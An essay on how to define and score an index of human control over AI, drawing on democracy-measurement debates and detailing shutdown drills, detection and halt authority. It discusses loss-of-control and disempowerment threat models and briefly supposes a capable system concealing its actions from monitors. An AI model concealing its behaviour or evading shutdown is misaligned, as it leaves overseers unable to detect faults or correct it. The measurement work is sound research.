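# Minimalist and maximalist definitions of human control for an AI control index

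## What an index of human control over AI would measure

An index of human control over artificial intelligence (AI) would be a yearly score of how far people govern the AI systems around them. No such index seems to be in use yet, though several related measures exist. It would rely on expert coding, in which specialists judge each case against written criteria. Political scientists have scored democracy this way for decades. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, scores countries on hundreds of indicators, many of them coded by experts, and keeps separate indices for different conceptions of democracy.

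An indicator is a single question that coders answer on a fixed scale. An index combines several indicators into one score using a formula called the aggregation rule, such as an average, a product or a minimum. The construct is the concept that the index is meant to measure. Here the construct is human control, and people who use that phrase disagree about what it covers.

Democracy researchers call definitions with few attributes minimalist and those with many maximalist. A minimalist definition of human control includes only the ability of humans to stop and correct AI systems. A maximalist definition also includes contestability, exit and meaningful influence. Contestability is the ability of people affected by a decision made or shaped by AI to challenge it before someone who can change it. Exit is the ability to refuse or leave an AI-run service or arrangement without unbearable hardship.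 Meaningful influence is the degree to which what people want affects what happens; merely consulting them does not count.

### Three invented societies

In Society A, a small board can halt any AI system in the country. The public has no part in this. If a model rejects a woman's loan application, she cannot appeal, and every other bank uses the same model. No vote affects how the country uses AI.

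In Society B, operators who order a system to stop succeed about half the time. Appeals, alternatives and public votes on AI are about as dependable.

In Society C, people appeal against AI decisions and often win. They can switch to a service run by humans, and they vote on where AI may be used at all. But nobody can reliably stop the largest AI systems.

An engineer who worries about runaway systems will probably say that A has the most human control of the three, and a lawyer who represents benefit claimants will probably say C. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

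| Society | Stop and correct | Contestability | Exit | Meaningful influence | Thin score | Thick score (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 |

The thin definition ranks the societies A, B, C, and the thick one ranks them C, B, A. The engineer and the lawyer can agree on every fact about all three societies and still rank them differently. Someone who thinks a society is only as much in control as its weakest part allows would rank B first, because B's weakest part scores 0.5, while A and C each have a part that scores 0.2 or below.

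### Why anyone wants the number

The main purpose of an index is to track a gradual loss of human control, which, unlike a sudden seizure of power by AI systems, would not happen on a particular date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It distinguishes explicit supports for that influence, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit ones, which exist because these systems have needed people to function. For example, a firm that needs workers must offer terms they will accept. Once AI does the labour and the thinking, the firm has less reason to offer such terms, and the explicit mechanisms can weaken at the same time.

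*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilization might fail, allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilization is going. Each decision to hand a task to a machine could be reasonable, but the decisions could together weaken the institutions for challenging and revising what the machines do. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) see danger in the fact that no single change appears catastrophic. They add that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion, and they propose some based on which coalitions can decide an outcome.

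In Section 6.2 of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for economic, cultural and political metrics of human influence, but concede that external reference points are lacking. Nobody has a society with a known quantity of human influence to check an index against. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities as telling beneficial augmentation of people from displacement of their influence, finding the thresholds past which that influence is critically compromised, and measuring how well interventions work. The same paper warns that human control may shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority. It suggests that time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might catch the decline earlier, once researchers have defined the concept clearly enough to look for it.

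Some people doubt that human influence is declining, or that it would decline in the way described. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, identifies an assumption common to all accounts of this kind, that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. An index does not need this assumption. If scores stayed level or rose through several years of rapid deployment, that would count against the hypothesis, so the index would be as useful to sceptics as to believers.

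Whether the series could play that role depends on the definition, though. Suppose that Society A was once a lively democracy with the same board and the same off switch. It has since lost its courts of appeal, its alternatives and its votes on AI. A thin index would have read 1.0 all the way down. The thick average can miss things too. Suppose that Society C once scored 0.8 for stopping and correcting and 0.6 on each of the other three parts. That also averages 0.65. Its ability to stop its largest systems could have collapsed from 0.8 to 0.2 while better appeals, easier exit and more votes held the total exactly where it was. (These histories are invented as well.)

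### What existing trackers count

Most existing trackers measure how much AI is used or how much it decides. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's growing influence across economic, cultural and social systems, and its stated motive is gradual disempowerment. The *AI Delegation Curve* is a single number from 0 to 100, meant to show what percentage of consequential decisions AI makes. It covers nine domains, including algorithmic trading, credit decisions, medical diagnostics and hiring, and scores each one using three or four indicators from sources such as regulatory filings, surveys and company transparency reports. It is modeled on the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

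Delegation is worth recording, but it is different from control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if everybody uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost power in any important sense, and many will be glad of the help. If societies A, B and C each handed 60 percent of their lending decisions to AI, they would get the same delegation score for lending, even though a rejected borrower can do nothing in A and can appeal or go elsewhere in C.

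The post suggests adding other evidence to the adoption figures: interviews with people who use AI in a given sector, their own reports of whether they feel disempowered, and tests of the people who are supposed to supervise the AI. In such a test, someone sends a human overseer cases that should raise an alarm and counts how many the overseer approves. An overseer who approves them all is only rubber-stamping. The test is a good, inexpensive idea and would probably catch many failures of attention. But a commenter under the post pointed out that it would miss an institution that spots the problem and does nothing because it fears liability.

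Other researchers have measured disempowerment itself on a much smaller scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations between people and AI assistants for what it calls situational disempowerment, one aspect of an individual's power that can be studied in practice. It found that assistants wrote complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, but the reasons are uncertain. Because the study examines individual conversations, its method could not show whether Society C can shut down its largest systems, however many conversations it covered.

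Country rankings come closer in method, because they rate whole countries against set criteria. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* began in 2021 with 30 countries and 12 metrics, and later grew to 50 countries. It rates how well AI policies and practices fit democratic values. The Global Index on Responsible AI, from the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, covers 135 countries in its second edition. Financial Nigeria reported in July 2026 that this edition finds strategies, laws and international commitments increasing faster than enforcement capacity, oversight systems and transparency rules. A control index would have to account for that gap, because coders who gave credit for statutes would record a gain in control in many places where officials had no more control than before.

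Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a dimension that seems very close to the missing construct. Its chapter on responsible AI calls this dimension "human oversight and contestability" and defines it to include the ability to challenge, appeal or override AI-assisted decisions, and access to effective redress. The chapter has sections on fairness, transparency and safety, among others, but none on this dimension, and it notes that there is little data mapping AI systems to any of its dimensions. Even with more data, the dimension would be hard to score, because its definition combines overriding a system and appealing against it in a single item. Society A has a perfect override and no appeal, and a single score could not show both.

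### From an idea to a score

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, give political scientists' standard account of how to turn a vague idea into a number. The account has four levels, which the table shows with invented examples for human control.

| Level | What it contains | Example for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The whole range of meanings people attach to a term | Everything writers have meant by humans being "in control" of AI |
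| Systematized concept | The specific formulation that a researcher adopts, usually with an explicit definition | The thin definition, or the thick one |
| Indicators | The questions and scoring procedures | "When operators ordered an AI system to halt last year, how often did it halt?", from 0 (never) to 4 (always) |
| Scores | The results for each case | Society C: 1 |

Researchers work down the levels by choosing a definition, writing questions for it, and scoring cases. They also work back up the levels. If coders found that a halted system in Society C was still running at another company, the researchers might reword the question to cover every copy. If such surprises kept coming, they might change the definition.

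The background concept of control is unusually unsettled. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even authors who discuss loss of control at length often fail to establish what control is. Much of the literature it surveys treats loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system. The paper instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, and could lose it through disruption alone, even if no AI gained control of anything. The paper adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. This applies to both the thin and the thick definitions. In Society A, for example, the "humans" who can stop the systems are the few members of its board.

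The choice between a thin and a thick definition belongs to the second level, the systematized concept. The usual tests of a measure operate at lower levels, so they do not assess that choice. Adcock and Collier consider a measurement valid when its scores meaningfully capture the systematized concept, and they treat disputes about the background concept separately. Their example is Mexico before 2000, the year its long-dominant party lost the presidency. Someone who objects to giving the country a democracy score of 5 out of 10 may think that the measure failed to capture the definition in use, or that the definition was a poor account of democracy.

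The same goes for Society A's score of 1.0 on the thin definition. A critic might say that the board has never halted a large system, in which case the coders need better evidence. Or she might say that a country whose people have no say is not under human control, however good its off switch. More evidence about the switch would not answer this second objection, because it is an objection to the definition.

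The choice is not arbitrary, because Adcock and Collier hold that established usage limits the plausible options. An index could not plausibly define control as the number of AI licences sold, for example. Within those limits, they advise researchers to argue from the goals of their work, and not to claim that the concept "really" means one thing. They also want more than a one-sentence definition, so the makers of an index should spell out the parts of their concept and how it relates to neighbouring concepts.

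### Thickness and strictness

A definition's thickness is the number of attributes it has, and its strictness is how much a coder must see before giving a high score on any one of them. These are separate choices, and people often confuse them by calling the thin definition "weak" or "undemanding". The questions in this table are illustrations.

| | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
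| Thin definition | Does the law let some official order an AI system to stop? | Did operators halt every one of the largest systems in unannounced drills this year? |
| Thick definition | The same question, and: do a complaints office, a service without AI and a public consultation exist? | The same question, and: do appeals change decisions, do people leave without heavy loss, and does AI use follow what the public wants? |

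If Society C had a shutdown law, it would do as well as Society A on the lenient thin question but fail the strict one, because its largest systems do not reliably stop. The results are entirely different, even though the definition has the same single attribute in both cases. A thick definition with lenient scoring can be very easy to satisfy. A government could meet it with a statute, a web form, a telephone line and a consultation whose responses nobody reads.

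The two choices also affect scores differently. Stricter scoring can lower a score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Adding attributes can raise a score, at least when the aggregation rule is an average. Society C's score rises from 0.2 to 0.65 when the index counts its appeals, exits and votes, although nobody has become better at stopping its largest systems.

Before anyone acts on an objection to the thin definition, they should establish whether it calls for a stricter test or another attribute. If the concern is that the board in Society A might press its button and nothing would happen, the index needs a stricter question about the button. If the concern is the woman whose loan was rejected, the definition needs another attribute, because no drill would detect her problem. Comparisons of the two definitions should also hold strictness constant. If an index-maker compared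 lenient thin scores with strict thick ones, Society A's score would drop a long way, and the index-maker could not tell how much of the drop came from the added attributes and how much from the stricter scoring.

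## How democracy researchers split between electoral and broader definitions

Democracy researchers have argued for decades about which attributes belong in the definition of democracy, and their choice can greatly change a country's score. The National Research Council's *Measuring Democracy*, a review for the US aid agency USAID, illustrates this with the question of when the United States became a democracy. If contested multiparty elections are enough, it became one in 1796, because George Washington had run unopposed before that. If a democracy cannot have slavery, the date is 1865. If women must be able to vote, it is 1920, and if Black citizens in the southern states must be able to vote too, it is 1965.

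### Schumpeter's definition and the rules for coding it

The electoral side of the dispute goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter and his book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine, in which the people have a common will and elect representatives to carry it out. He doubted that any common good existed that everyone could agree on, and he thought that politicians manufactured much of what passed for the people's will. So he defined democracy as a method of choosing leaders, who win the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". He thought that between elections voters should let the winners govern, without even bombarding them with letters.

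Schumpeter's definition does not require free discussion, though he expected competition for office to bring it in most cases. It does not require wide suffrage either. He held that each people could decide who belonged to it, and that a democracy could exclude people on grounds of economic status, religion or sex. He liked the definition partly because an observer could usually tell whether a country met it.

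Adam Przeworski and three colleagues turned the idea into a dataset for *Democracy and Development* (2000), a study of how regimes and economic growth affect each other. They counted a country as a democracy if contested elections filled its main offices. "Contested" meant that nobody knew the winner in advance, that whoever won took office, and that the losers would get another chance. José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Vreeland extended the data in *Democracy and Dictatorship Revisited* (2010). Under their rules, a country is a democracy only if it passes all four of these tests:

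1. Voters choose the chief executive, either directly or through a body that they elected.
2. Voters elect the legislature.
3. More than one party competes in the elections.
4. Power has changed hands under the same electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office.

Here is how the tests work out for five countries in 1990.

| Country | Elected executive | Elected legislature | More than one party | Power has changed hands | Result |
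|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Democracy |
| Papua New Guinea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Democracy |
| Mexico | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Dictatorship |
| Botswana | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Dictatorship |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No | No | Dictatorship |

The main defence of these rules is that they need little subjective judgement. Coders look up who held office, how that person got there and which parties stood, rather than judging how fair the election was or how free the press was. Two coders with the same records should reach the same answer, and a critic of a result can see exactly which test produced it. Przeworski's group also defended the yes-or-no format. In their view, some democracies may be more democratic than others, but a country whose rulers cannot lose an election is not democratic to any degree.

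Botswana is hard to classify because the same party won every election there from independence in 1966 through 2019. Perhaps voters kept choosing it and it would have left office after a defeat, but coders could not know that until it lost. Because of this doubt, the rule classifies Botswana as a dictatorship. Its designers knew that it would misclassify some real democracies, but they preferred that error to calling some dictatorships democracies. Their dataset flags the doubtful cases so that other researchers can recode them.

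Botswana's ruling party finally lost an election in 2024 and handed over power. A coder applying the alternation rule now could reclassify decades of the country's history from dictatorship to democracy, although nothing about those decades has changed. This would take some judgement, though much less than most democracy indices need. Botswana lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in the 1990s, so the coder would have to decide whether the electoral rules had stayed the same.

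### What the electoral measures miss

Sweden and Papua New Guinea get the same score under these rules, even in years when their elections differ greatly. In 2002, violence and stolen ballot boxes in Papua New Guinea's Southern Highlands led officials to declare the election failed in six seats, but the country still passed all four tests. Cheibub and his colleagues could fairly answer that they wanted to know whether rulers can lose office, and that in both countries rulers do.

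Collier and Adcock's *Democracy and Dichotomies* (1999) recommends choosing between yes-or-no and graded measures according to the goals of the research, and shows that the choice affects findings. In one of its examples, the political scientist Zachary Elkins studied whether a country's regime affects how often it starts wars. A graded measure showed effects that built up step by step along the scale, which a yes-or-no measure would have hidden. In his work on political stability, a single cutoff could hide a relationship that appeared when he used a different one.

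The case against a yes-or-no score seems close to decisive for an index meant to catch a gradual loss of control, because the score would stay at "yes" through years of decline and then flip. Fixing this requires more than two scores but not more attributes, since a single attribute can be scored on a scale with as many steps as coders can tell apart.

A measure with many points on its scale still misses whatever its definition leaves out. Polity2, a widely used measure with data back to 1800, scores countries on a 21-point scale from −10 to 10. The National Research Council describes its three components as executive recruitment, executive constraints and political competition, none of which covers who may vote. Polity2 therefore gives the United States the top score of 10 for decades in which most women could not vote and southern states kept most Black citizens from the polls. It also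 puts apartheid South Africa in the democratic half of the scale, because the white minority held competitive elections.

The same gap matters less in a dataset that begins after the Second World War, because by then most countries with real elections let nearly all adults vote. Switzerland is one exception. It did not let women vote in national elections until 1971, but it counts as a democracy before then under the four tests.

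A suffrage requirement is better treated as a separate attribute than as a stricter standard for the elections already in the definition. A country can have fierce competition for votes even when few people may vote. The Soviet Union let practically every adult vote, but for a single candidate. Because competition and inclusion can vary separately, a researcher loses information by scoring them together.

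### Dahl's polyarchy

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal, a political system that is completely or almost completely responsive to all its citizens. He used "polyarchy" for existing, imperfect systems that have a good deal of both competition, which he called "contestation", and inclusion. Apartheid South Africa did well on contestation and badly on inclusion, while the Soviet Union was the reverse.

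Dahl's reasoning starts from the ideal. If a government is to respond to its citizens as equals, they must be able to form preferences, to express them to one another and to the government, and to have the government weigh them equally. He then worked out what institutions in a large country would have to guarantee for this to happen, and arrived at eight things:

- freedom to form and join organizations
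- freedom of expression
- the right to vote
- eligibility for public office
- the right of political leaders to compete for support
- alternative sources of information
- free and fair elections
- institutions that make government policies depend on votes and other expressions of preference

Two of these, free expression and alternative information, are not about elections. Supporters of including them argue that an election means little without them. If the government owns the only newspaper, voters may have no idea what they are voting on, even if the ballots are counted honestly. Defenders of the electoral definition reply that researchers should study how elections and freedoms are related, not settle the question by definition.

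The last guarantee on the list is the closest to meaningful influence, but Dahl's later lists, of seven items and then six, replaced it with a requirement that elected officials have constitutional control over policy. A coder can check this quickly by reading the constitution. But it is a weaker requirement, since officials can hold all the power the constitution gives them and still ignore what voters want. Anyone who writes an indicator for meaningful influence over AI will be tempted to measure formal authority instead, because it is easier to check.

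Latin American cases led some researchers to state explicitly a requirement that earlier definitions of democracy had taken for granted, that elected governments have effective power to govern. Chile returned to elected civilian government in 1990, but Augusto Pinochet, the outgoing dictator, stayed on as head of the army until 1998, and the president had no power to dismiss him. Voters had chosen a government that could not govern in certain areas. David Collier and Steven Levitsky describe the added requirement in *Democracy ‘with Adjectives’* (1996), their survey of the definitions in use.

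Møller and Skaaning, in *Requisites of Democracy*, order many of these definitions from thinner to thicker, starting with competitive elections and adding requirements such as political liberties, the rule of law and social rights. They find that most recent democratizations produced only competitive elections. A Schumpeterian measure would record each of these as a complete success, while a broader one would show that these countries met only the less demanding definitions. Skaaning, Gerring and Bartusevičius (2015) later built a scale with similarly ordered steps in *A Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy*.

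A dataset can define democracy more narrowly than the theorist it is said to follow. The political scientists Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato say that their dataset follows Dahl. In *Varieties of Measurement*, Møller and Skaaning (2021) point out that it omits freedom of speech and association and requires only a minimum level of suffrage, which puts it closer to Schumpeter. The dataset's newest edition includes a second version that also requires at least half of adult women to have the right to vote.

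### Six conceptions that can pull against each other

Dahl's list is still mostly about elections and the freedoms that support them. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2011) set out the approach behind V-Dem in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy*. They argued that the word "democracy" covers several different ideals, which researchers should measure separately, and they described six. The last column of this table gives examples of changes that would raise a country's score.

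| Conception | Central question | A change that would raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral | Do free and fair multiparty elections before a broad electorate fill government offices? | Officials stop barring opposition candidates |
| Liberal | Is power limited, and are individual rights secure? | Courts gain the power to strike down laws |
| Majoritarian | Does the majority rule? | An upper house loses its veto |
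| Participatory | Do ordinary citizens take part in politics? | More citizens vote in referendums |
| Deliberative | Do decisions come out of public reasoning? | Ministers must publish and defend their reasons |
| Egalitarian | Do all citizens have equal political power? | A cap on donations limits the influence of the rich |

The liberal and majoritarian conceptions conflict most directly. If a constitutional court strikes down a law that most voters support, the country becomes more democratic by the liberal standard and less so by the majoritarian one. A researcher who averaged the two might find no change. Other pairs clash less often. Compulsory voting, which Australia has, raises participation and narrows the turnout gap between rich and poor, but a liberal could object that it takes away the freedom not to vote. Limits on campaign spending can make political influence more equal while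 restricting what people may spend on political speech. A referendum can bring in millions of voters who have had little chance to discuss the question.

No country could therefore score perfectly on all six conceptions, and adding attributes to a definition does not necessarily make it more demanding in one consistent direction. For this reason, the article does not recommend combining the six into a single score. V-Dem later published overall indices for five of the conceptions, leaving out the majoritarian one.

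### What the broad measures let in

The indices from Freedom House, an American organization that has rated countries since the 1970s, are broad in a less principled way. Its Political Rights Index covers corruption as well as elections. The National Research Council quotes the questions Freedom House used in 2007. Coders had to consider whether the government was free of excessive bureaucratic regulation, whether independent auditors could work without political pressure, whether whistle-blowers had legal protection, and how the country scored on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. Freedom House's civil liberties index includes whether people can buy and sell land.

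These things matter to people's lives, but it is hard to see why having too many permits should lower a country's political rights score. The index's breadth also did not make it good at telling countries apart. In 2004 Freedom House gave its best score for political rights to 58 countries, including Sweden, Nauru, South Africa, Bulgaria and the United States. The National Research Council doubted that the quality of democracy was really the same in all of them.

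Other broad measures have similar trouble. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German rating of countries in political and economic transition, includes the stability of democratic institutions in its definition of democracy. Møller and Skaaning object that how democratic a country is and how long its democracy is likely to last are separate questions. A country that held its first honest election last year may be fragile, but that does not make the election less honest. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index has 60 indicators and covers political culture, including how far citizens trust and support democratic institutions. The Unit defends this by saying that a healthy culture keeps democracy going. Møller and Skaaning accept that there are good arguments for broad definitions but do not think this is one of them, because something that keeps democracy going need not be part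 of democracy.

In *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy: Alternative Indices* (2002), Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen warned against both maximalist definitions, which include attributes irrelevant to the concept, and minimalist ones, which exclude relevant attributes. Few or no real cases may satisfy a maximalist definition, and researchers who use one can no longer study how its parts relate to one another. For example, if they define democracy as including a market economy, they cannot then ask whether markets help democracy. Almost every case satisfies a minimalist definition, so important differences between cases disappear.

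They also warned against two mistakes in arranging attributes. Redundancy means counting the same thing twice, and conflation means putting different things under one heading. Freedom House's corruption questions risk redundancy, because a coder judges a country's corruption and then also considers another organization's judgement of it. Stanford HAI's dimension for "human oversight and contestability" conflates two different things.

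The two warnings are sound, but they do not settle which definition to use. Everyone agrees that a definition should include relevant attributes and exclude irrelevant ones. Schumpeter thought suffrage was irrelevant, while Dahl thought it was half of the subject. Deciding which of them was wrong requires a theory of what democracy is for, which the warnings do not provide.

### Munck's extension beyond elections

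Munck proposed such a theory in *What Is Democracy?* (2014). He bases democracy on political freedom and political equality, and asks what these principles require in each part of political life. In elections, they require familiar features such as competition and universal suffrage. But elections only settle who holds office. Munck argues that the principles also apply to government decision-making and to the social context of politics. In his view, decision-making institutions are democratic to the extent that a majority of citizens can change the status quo, and the social context must not reduce freedom and equality to formalities.

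Under the constitution that Pinochet's government left behind in Chile, changing some important laws required the votes of four sevenths of legislators. A majority could win an election, form a government, and still be unable to change the law it had campaigned on. An electoral measure would miss this because nothing was wrong with the election. Social context matters too. If one landowner in a village could evict any tenant and usually learned how each of them voted, the tenants would have the same right to vote as everyone else but would take a large risk by using it freely.

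Munck's decision-making standard is openly majoritarian, so someone who holds the liberal conception would reject much of it. A supermajority rule that frustrates a majority may be a minority's only protection. The social standard needs a threshold, because wealth and education affect politics everywhere, and reasonable coders could disagree about when a right has become a formality. Still, Munck's additions have a better claim to belong than Freedom House's permits do, because he derives each of them from the same two principles that justify elections, which gives critics reasoning they can dispute.

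Munck's proposal also separates how broad a definition is from whether it concerns processes or outcomes. Writers often confuse the two, and tend to call narrow definitions "procedural" and broad ones "substantive". Munck's definition is broad but concerns processes. It requires that a majority be able to change a law, but not that the majority pass particular laws. A narrow definition can also concern outcomes. Each cell of the following table gives one invented example for democracy and one for AI.

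| | About processes | About outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Few attributes | Voters can remove their rulers. Operators can halt an AI system. | Laws match what most citizens want. No AI system caused a disaster this year. |
| Many attributes | Voters can remove their rulers, majorities can change laws, and poverty does not make votes meaningless. Operators can halt AI systems, and people can appeal, leave and influence how AI is used. | The country is rich, equal and well run. AI is safe, wages are rising and everyone shares the gains. |

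The outcome column lists things people want, some of which may matter more than control. But a society could go a year without an AI disaster through luck, or because its systems happened to behave well, even if nobody could have stopped them. It could also have excellent control and a bad year. Critics who call a thick definition of control a wish list for a good society may therefore be right about wages, which are an outcome, but they would be wrong about appeals, because a right to appeal is a process that people have even when they lose.

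### How far the comparison with AI goes

An index of human control would face several of the same problems. Polity2 gives the United States full marks for elections that excluded most of the population, and the thin definition gives Society A full marks for an off switch that belongs to a small board. Both measures accurately record a real power without accounting for who holds it. An official who has every legal right to halt an AI system but no access to the data centre where it runs would resemble Chile's first elected governments after Pinochet. Scholars of Latin America had to add effective power to their definition of democracy, but an index-maker could include it in the definition of control from the start.

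The attributes of control can also conflict, as the six conceptions of democracy do. Suppose people who depend on an AI system could ask a court to suspend any shutdown order until a judge had heard them. This would increase contestability, because they could challenge a decision that affects them, but it would make the system harder to stop.

None of the six conceptions is about exit, perhaps because most people cannot easily leave one state for another. Someone who rejects a bank's lending model, by contrast, may be able to find another bank. Index-makers would probably have to look outside democracy research for a way to score exit.

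The largest difference is in the evidence. Elections are public events. The law sets roughly when the next one is due, rival parties watch the count, and newspapers print the result, so Cheibub and his colleagues could write rules that needed little judgement. A halt order may go out inside a company, about a system few outsiders know exists, and leave no public trace. A harder problem is that there may be no order to find. If a country's operators halted no large systems last year, the record would look the same whether nothing went wrong, someone who should have given the order did not dare, or the systems would not have stopped.

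A control index would face a worse version of the Botswana problem. Coders could not tell whether Botswana's ruling party would accept defeat, because it had never lost, so they marked the country down while they waited to find out. A control index could likewise give a low score to any society that has never had to халt a large AI system, but that would penalize societies for not having needed to. It could instead give credit for the legal power to halt one, but then it would measure only what the law says. Democracy researchers waited more than half a century for a real test in Botswana. Waiting is less attractive for a control index, because a failed test might be the disaster the index was supposed to help prevent. Past tests would also become less informative over time. An election is fairly good evidence about the next one if the rules stay the same, but a successful halt two years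 ago may have involved a much less capable system on different hardware.

Human control of AI is easier to test than democracy in one respect, because operators can rehearse a shutdown, whereas a mock election defeat would not show whether a government would really leave office. Operators can give the order without warning on an ordinary working day, see what stops and how long it takes, and have an outsider record the result. A drill differs from an emergency, in which money is at stake and people disagree about whether to act. But it would give the thin definition of control something like the public, dated event that elections give Schumpeter's definition of democracy.

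## The thin definition: humans can stop and correct AI systems

The thin definition requires more than a working off switch. Suppose a city's ambulance service lets an AI system choose which vehicle answers each emergency call, and one week the system starts sending too few vehicles to the eastern districts. To stop and correct it, someone has to detect the problem, someone with authority has to decide to act, the system has to halt, and someone has to correct its effects or its behaviour. Coders should score these four steps separately, because an organisation can be good at one and very bad at the next.

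### What a coder would look for at each step

For detection, a coder would ask what the ambulance service records, who reads the records, and whether anyone has planted a fault to see if the staff notice. The most useful number is probably the time between the first sign of a real problem and someone understanding it. Detection fails when nobody looks at the records, or when a supervisor sees slow responses in the east and wrongly blames roadworks. A more capable system might conceal what it is doing, and then having more staff read the same records would not help much.

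To assess the decision to stop a system, the coder needs to know who specifically can order a halt, even in the middle of the night, what evidence that person needs, and what happens to their career if the alarm turns out to be false. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to stop advanced AI, gives the example of a Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the factory and nobody may punish them for it. The paper also describes how the Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Decisions can also fail because the authority belongs to a committee that meets once a month, or because the person who holds it never hears about the problem.

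To assess the halt, the coder would want the results of unannounced drills, especially the share of running copies that stopped. A copy may keep running at a contractor nobody thought to call, or staff may have forgotten that a system exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found AI agents (AI software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) running without approval. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and they warn readers to treat it as rough. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, no order to stop can reach every copy.

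Correction requires the ambulance service to deal with the effects of a fault, by sending vehicles to the people still waiting, and to change the behaviour, by repairing or replacing the system. A coder can check the repair by recreating the conditions that produced the fault. The effects are harder to correct, since nobody can reverse the death of a patient who waited too long. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that people have meaningful control over an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. A coder scoring a fast system with irreversible effects would therefore need to look at what people can block in advance, because a halt would come too late.

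### An illustrative five-point scale

The scale below could apply to any of the four steps. The examples are for the halt.

| Score | Meaning | Example for the ambulance system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No authority | The supplier runs the system, and the city has no right to stop it |
| 1 | Authority on paper | The contract lets the duty manager order a halt, but she has no way to carry it out |
| 2 | Untested means | She has a shutdown procedure that nobody has tried |
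| 3 | Tested means | An outsider watched the system stop in an unannounced drill |
| 4 | Means used successfully under real pressure | She stopped the system during a real fault, on a busy night |

The most important gap is between scores of 2 and 3. For scores up to 2, the coder relies on documents and the organisation's claims, and organisations that know they are being scored have an incentive to produce good documents. Scores of 3 and above are based on an event that another person could have observed.

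Each step needs its own kind of test. A shutdown drill tests the halt but not whether a manager would order it in a crisis. A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented emergency, tests that better. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two such exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology ran in April and June 2025 around a loss of control at an AI company. They showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. An organisation should not get a 3 for holding an exercise if the exercise went badly.

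The scale has no step for means of control that failed when used. The simplest rule would be to lower the score to 1 after a failure, because the authority still exists but the means do not work. A repair would raise the score to 2, and a successful test of the repaired version would raise it to 3.

A score of 4 should also expire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a capability-control gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them, and acknowledges that neither has an agreed measure. A thin index would be an attempt to measure the human capacity. If the coders let a manager keep her 4 after the city installed a far more capable system, the index would miss the widening gap. They could instead require a new test for each major version.

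Coders should not give extra points for many halts. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent intervention may come from watchful supervision or from poor control earlier on. They think it is better to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before a halt was needed.

### Who already uses the thin notion

Most current definitions of "loss of control" describe people being unable to stop or correct AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, treats control as lost when people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control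 and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, argue that existing definitions of loss of control vary too much to guide policy, and propose grading events by how severe the harm is and how long it persists. The mildest grade is "deviation". In "bounded" loss of control, the harm is severe but people could still contain it, and in "strict" loss of control they never could. These grades describe how bad a failure is, but an index would also have to score years without failures, so it needs to measure people's ability to stop and correct AI systems. Chin and colleagues' wider definition, under which humanity can lose control without any AI system gaining it, falls outside the thin definition.

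European law covers all four steps. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to detect anomalies, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit and education.

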